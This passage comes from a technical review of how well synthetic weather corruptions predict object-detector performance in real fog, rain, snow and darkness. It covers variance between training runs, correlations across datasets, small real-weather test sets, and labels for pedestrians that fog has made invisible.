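Mohamed and Huang also compared ways of preparing a detector before training it on real fog. The detector's AP was 25.5 ± 0.2 without preparation and 27.9 ± 1.1 with preparation on an older set of synthetic fog images. Even this gain, the largest in the comparison, falls just short of significance at the 5% level in a standard test on these figures. They say in one passage that the training on real fog used one random seed and in another that it used three, so the ± values may not all measure the same thing.

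AP doesn't show how runs differ at a fixed threshold. Feifel and colleagues found that the best threshold can vary greatly between runs of the same design. A manufacturer that retrains its detector should therefore repeat the safety test on the new version, even if its AP hasn't changed.

Resampling the test images and repeating the training measure different sources of variation, so neither can replace the other. *SNAP-UQ* (2025), which estimates uncertainty in networks on very small devices, computes a bootstrap interval for each training run and averages the intervals. This avoids treating the same test images as new data in every run, but the averaged interval leaves out the variation between runs, which has to be reported separately.

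### Do synthetic corruptions predict real weather?

More images and more training runs can't correct a simulation that differs from real weather. Michaelis and colleagues looked for a link between simulated corruptions and real conditions in two datasets. The fog in Foggy Cityscapes is itself simulated, so using it only compares one simulation with another. BDD100K has images taken in real weather and at night. They trained Faster R-CNN on only its clear or daytime images, and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy conditions. They kept these test sets the same size because AP tends to fall as a test set grows.

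They compared the same three kinds of training images as in the corruption benchmark. The table shows AP:

| Test images | Original | Stylised | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 36.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| Simulated fog, visibility about 600 m | 30.2 | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| Simulated fog, about 300 m | 25.1 | 24.7 | 29.9 |
| Simulated fog, about 150 m | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, clear | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
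| Real rain | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| Real snow | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| Real night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |

Combined training scored highest on the synthetic corruptions and in all six degraded conditions here, which Michaelis and colleagues take as evidence of a connection. This evidence is weaker than six independent results would be, because the results come from only three pairs of trained detectors, one for rain and snow, one for night and one for fog. The gains of 0.4 points in rain and 0.6 in snow are also no larger than the variation between training runs that Mohamed and Huang found. The gains of 2.0 to 7.5 points in fog are much harder to explain by chance.

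Training on stylised images alone beat ordinary training on the corrupted Cityscapes images and in the thickest simulated fog, but it was 4.7 to 6.6 points worse in the real rain, snow and darkness of BDD100K. The BDD100K detectors were trained on different images, so this isn't a direct test of the same networks. Still, choosing between the two methods by their scores on corrupted street scenes would have meant picking the worse one for BDD100K's real conditions.

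Real rain cost the ordinary detector only 0.2 points. That doesn't mean rain is harmless, because many images labelled "rainy" show only wet roads.

### Newer comparisons

The largest recent comparison covers segmentation, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks trained on Cityscapes on the fifteen standard corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed across the networks, where a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement on a straight line:

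| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | ACDC overall | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, so that researchers don't need to collect real images. The correlation of 0.759 accounts for about 58% of the variance between networks in real conditions, and some of it may arise because strong networks do better on everything. It also reflects the order of the networks, not how much accuracy each one loses. For fog, the correlation accounts for about 12% of the variance, and synthetic frost predicted real fog better than synthetic fog did. The brightness corruption matches night poorly, as expected, because it makes images lighter.

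A related benchmark, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), tested 61 object detectors, but only on synthetic corruptions. Its comparison with real conditions again covers only segmentation.

Mohamed and Huang did test detectors on real fog, using 1,140 images from a dataset called Seeing Through Fog. The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP, with standard deviations between training runs:

| Training images | Simulated fog, 150 m | Real fog |
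|---|---|---|
| Clear | 26.4 ± 0.7 | 6.5 ± 0.1 |
| Fog at 150 m | 31.9 ± 0.3 | 6.3 ± 0.1 |
| Fog at 50 to 300 m | 31.9 ± 0.3 | 5.9 ± 0.1 |

Training on simulated fog raised AP by 5.5 points in simulated fog but slightly lowered it in real fog. However, all the scores in real fog are very low. The real images come from a different region, which probably explains much of the drop. The small standard deviations don't make the ranking reliable, because every run used the same 1,140 images.

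In 440 side-by-side judgements, 22 participants chose Mohamed and Huang's simulated fog as more realistic than an older simulation 93% of the time. But detectors trained with the two kinds of fog showed no significant difference in AP when both simulations used the same depth estimates.

A close match in AP can also mislead. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) reports that a detector had an AP of 19.9 in its heaviest simulated rain and 19.1 in real rain from ACDC. Almost any corruption will match a given AP at some strength, whether or not it causes the same errors. In the same test, an older rain simulation at medium intensity also came close to the real-rain score. A stronger check would compare misses and false alarms separately, at the same threshold and for objects of the same size.

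### Different streets and few images

Images taken in bad weather seldom have a matching image of the same scene in clear weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measures clear-weather performance on BDD100K and bad-weather performance on ACDC, so the dataset changes along with the weather. The change of dataset can affect the results more than the weather does. In tests by Oksuz and colleagues, changing the dataset raised the LRP error more than corrupting the images did.

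*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) avoids the problem by rendering identical scenes in different weather to test how well drones are detected. Snow raised the miss rate by 15.8 points and fog raised it by 12.7, while the share of false boxes hardly changed. Because the scenes were the same, the rendered weather must have caused the extra misses, but the test can't show that real snow would have the same effect.

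Becker and colleagues also note that their measures of distortion strength compare a degraded image with its clean original. Real fog images have no clean original, so a tester can't use these measures to find the synthetic level that matches a foggy street. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, instead adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until selected appearance statistics fall within the range of real photographs. It doesn't test whether detectors or counters rank in the same order on the synthetic images as on real ones.

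Real-weather sets are also small. The BDD100K validation images include only 13 labelled as foggy, too few for Michaelis and colleagues to use, and the Foggy Driving dataset has 101. DAWN has 1,027 released images for four kinds of weather, about 257 for each. If a tester sets half aside to choose thresholds, about 128 are left for each kind, and even a detector that draws no false boxes on those images could have a true rate of 0.02 FPPI.

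Taylor and colleagues found that a shared threshold exceeded the miss budget in fog in 98% of their 200 DAWN splits, so the result clearly didn't depend on a lucky split. But all the splits reuse the same small set of fog photographs, so the 98% isn't a level of confidence that the result would hold for fog elsewhere. DAWN also has no official split, and *Robust Onion* (2026) lists 926 images for it rather than 1,027, so two papers that both report "DAWN" results may have used different images.

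### Labels for people no one can see

Synthetically corrupted images keep the boxes drawn by hand on the clean images, even when the corruption hides the objects in them. In Mohamed and Huang's data, the foggy images have the same boxes as the clear ones. With their thickest fog, a visibility of 50 metres, only 0.25% of the contrast is left at 100 metres. A pedestrian at that distance who differed from the background by 100 grey levels now differs by a quarter of a level, which an 8-bit image can't store, so every detector misses that person at any usable threshold.

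Labels for people who are no longer visible in the corrupted image make detectors look more alike. If detector A finds 80% of the visible people and detector B finds 90%, but fog has completely hidden 20% of all labelled people, their recalls become 64% and 72%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8.

In images of real fog, annotators can usually label only the people they can see, so anyone hidden by the fog is missing from the ground truth and can't count as a miss. Labels for simulated fog include these hidden people. Recall can therefore look better in real fog than in simulated fog of the same density, even if the simulation is perfect.

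*CrowdCC* measures how many labels its corruptions invalidate by hiding people. For its occlusion effect, the number of invalidated labels more than triples from the first severity level to the third. A detection benchmark could make the same measurement, using human viewers or a contrast limit to determine who is still visible. Detector failures shouldn't be the criterion, since that would exclude the misses that the test is meant to find. The hidden people should then be marked as "ignore" regions, like those in the Caltech benchmark.

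A safety report needs recall both with and without the people hidden by fog. Recall for visible people shows how well the detector works, while recall for everyone shows what share of people the vehicle fails to detect in that fog, which matters for how fast it should drive.
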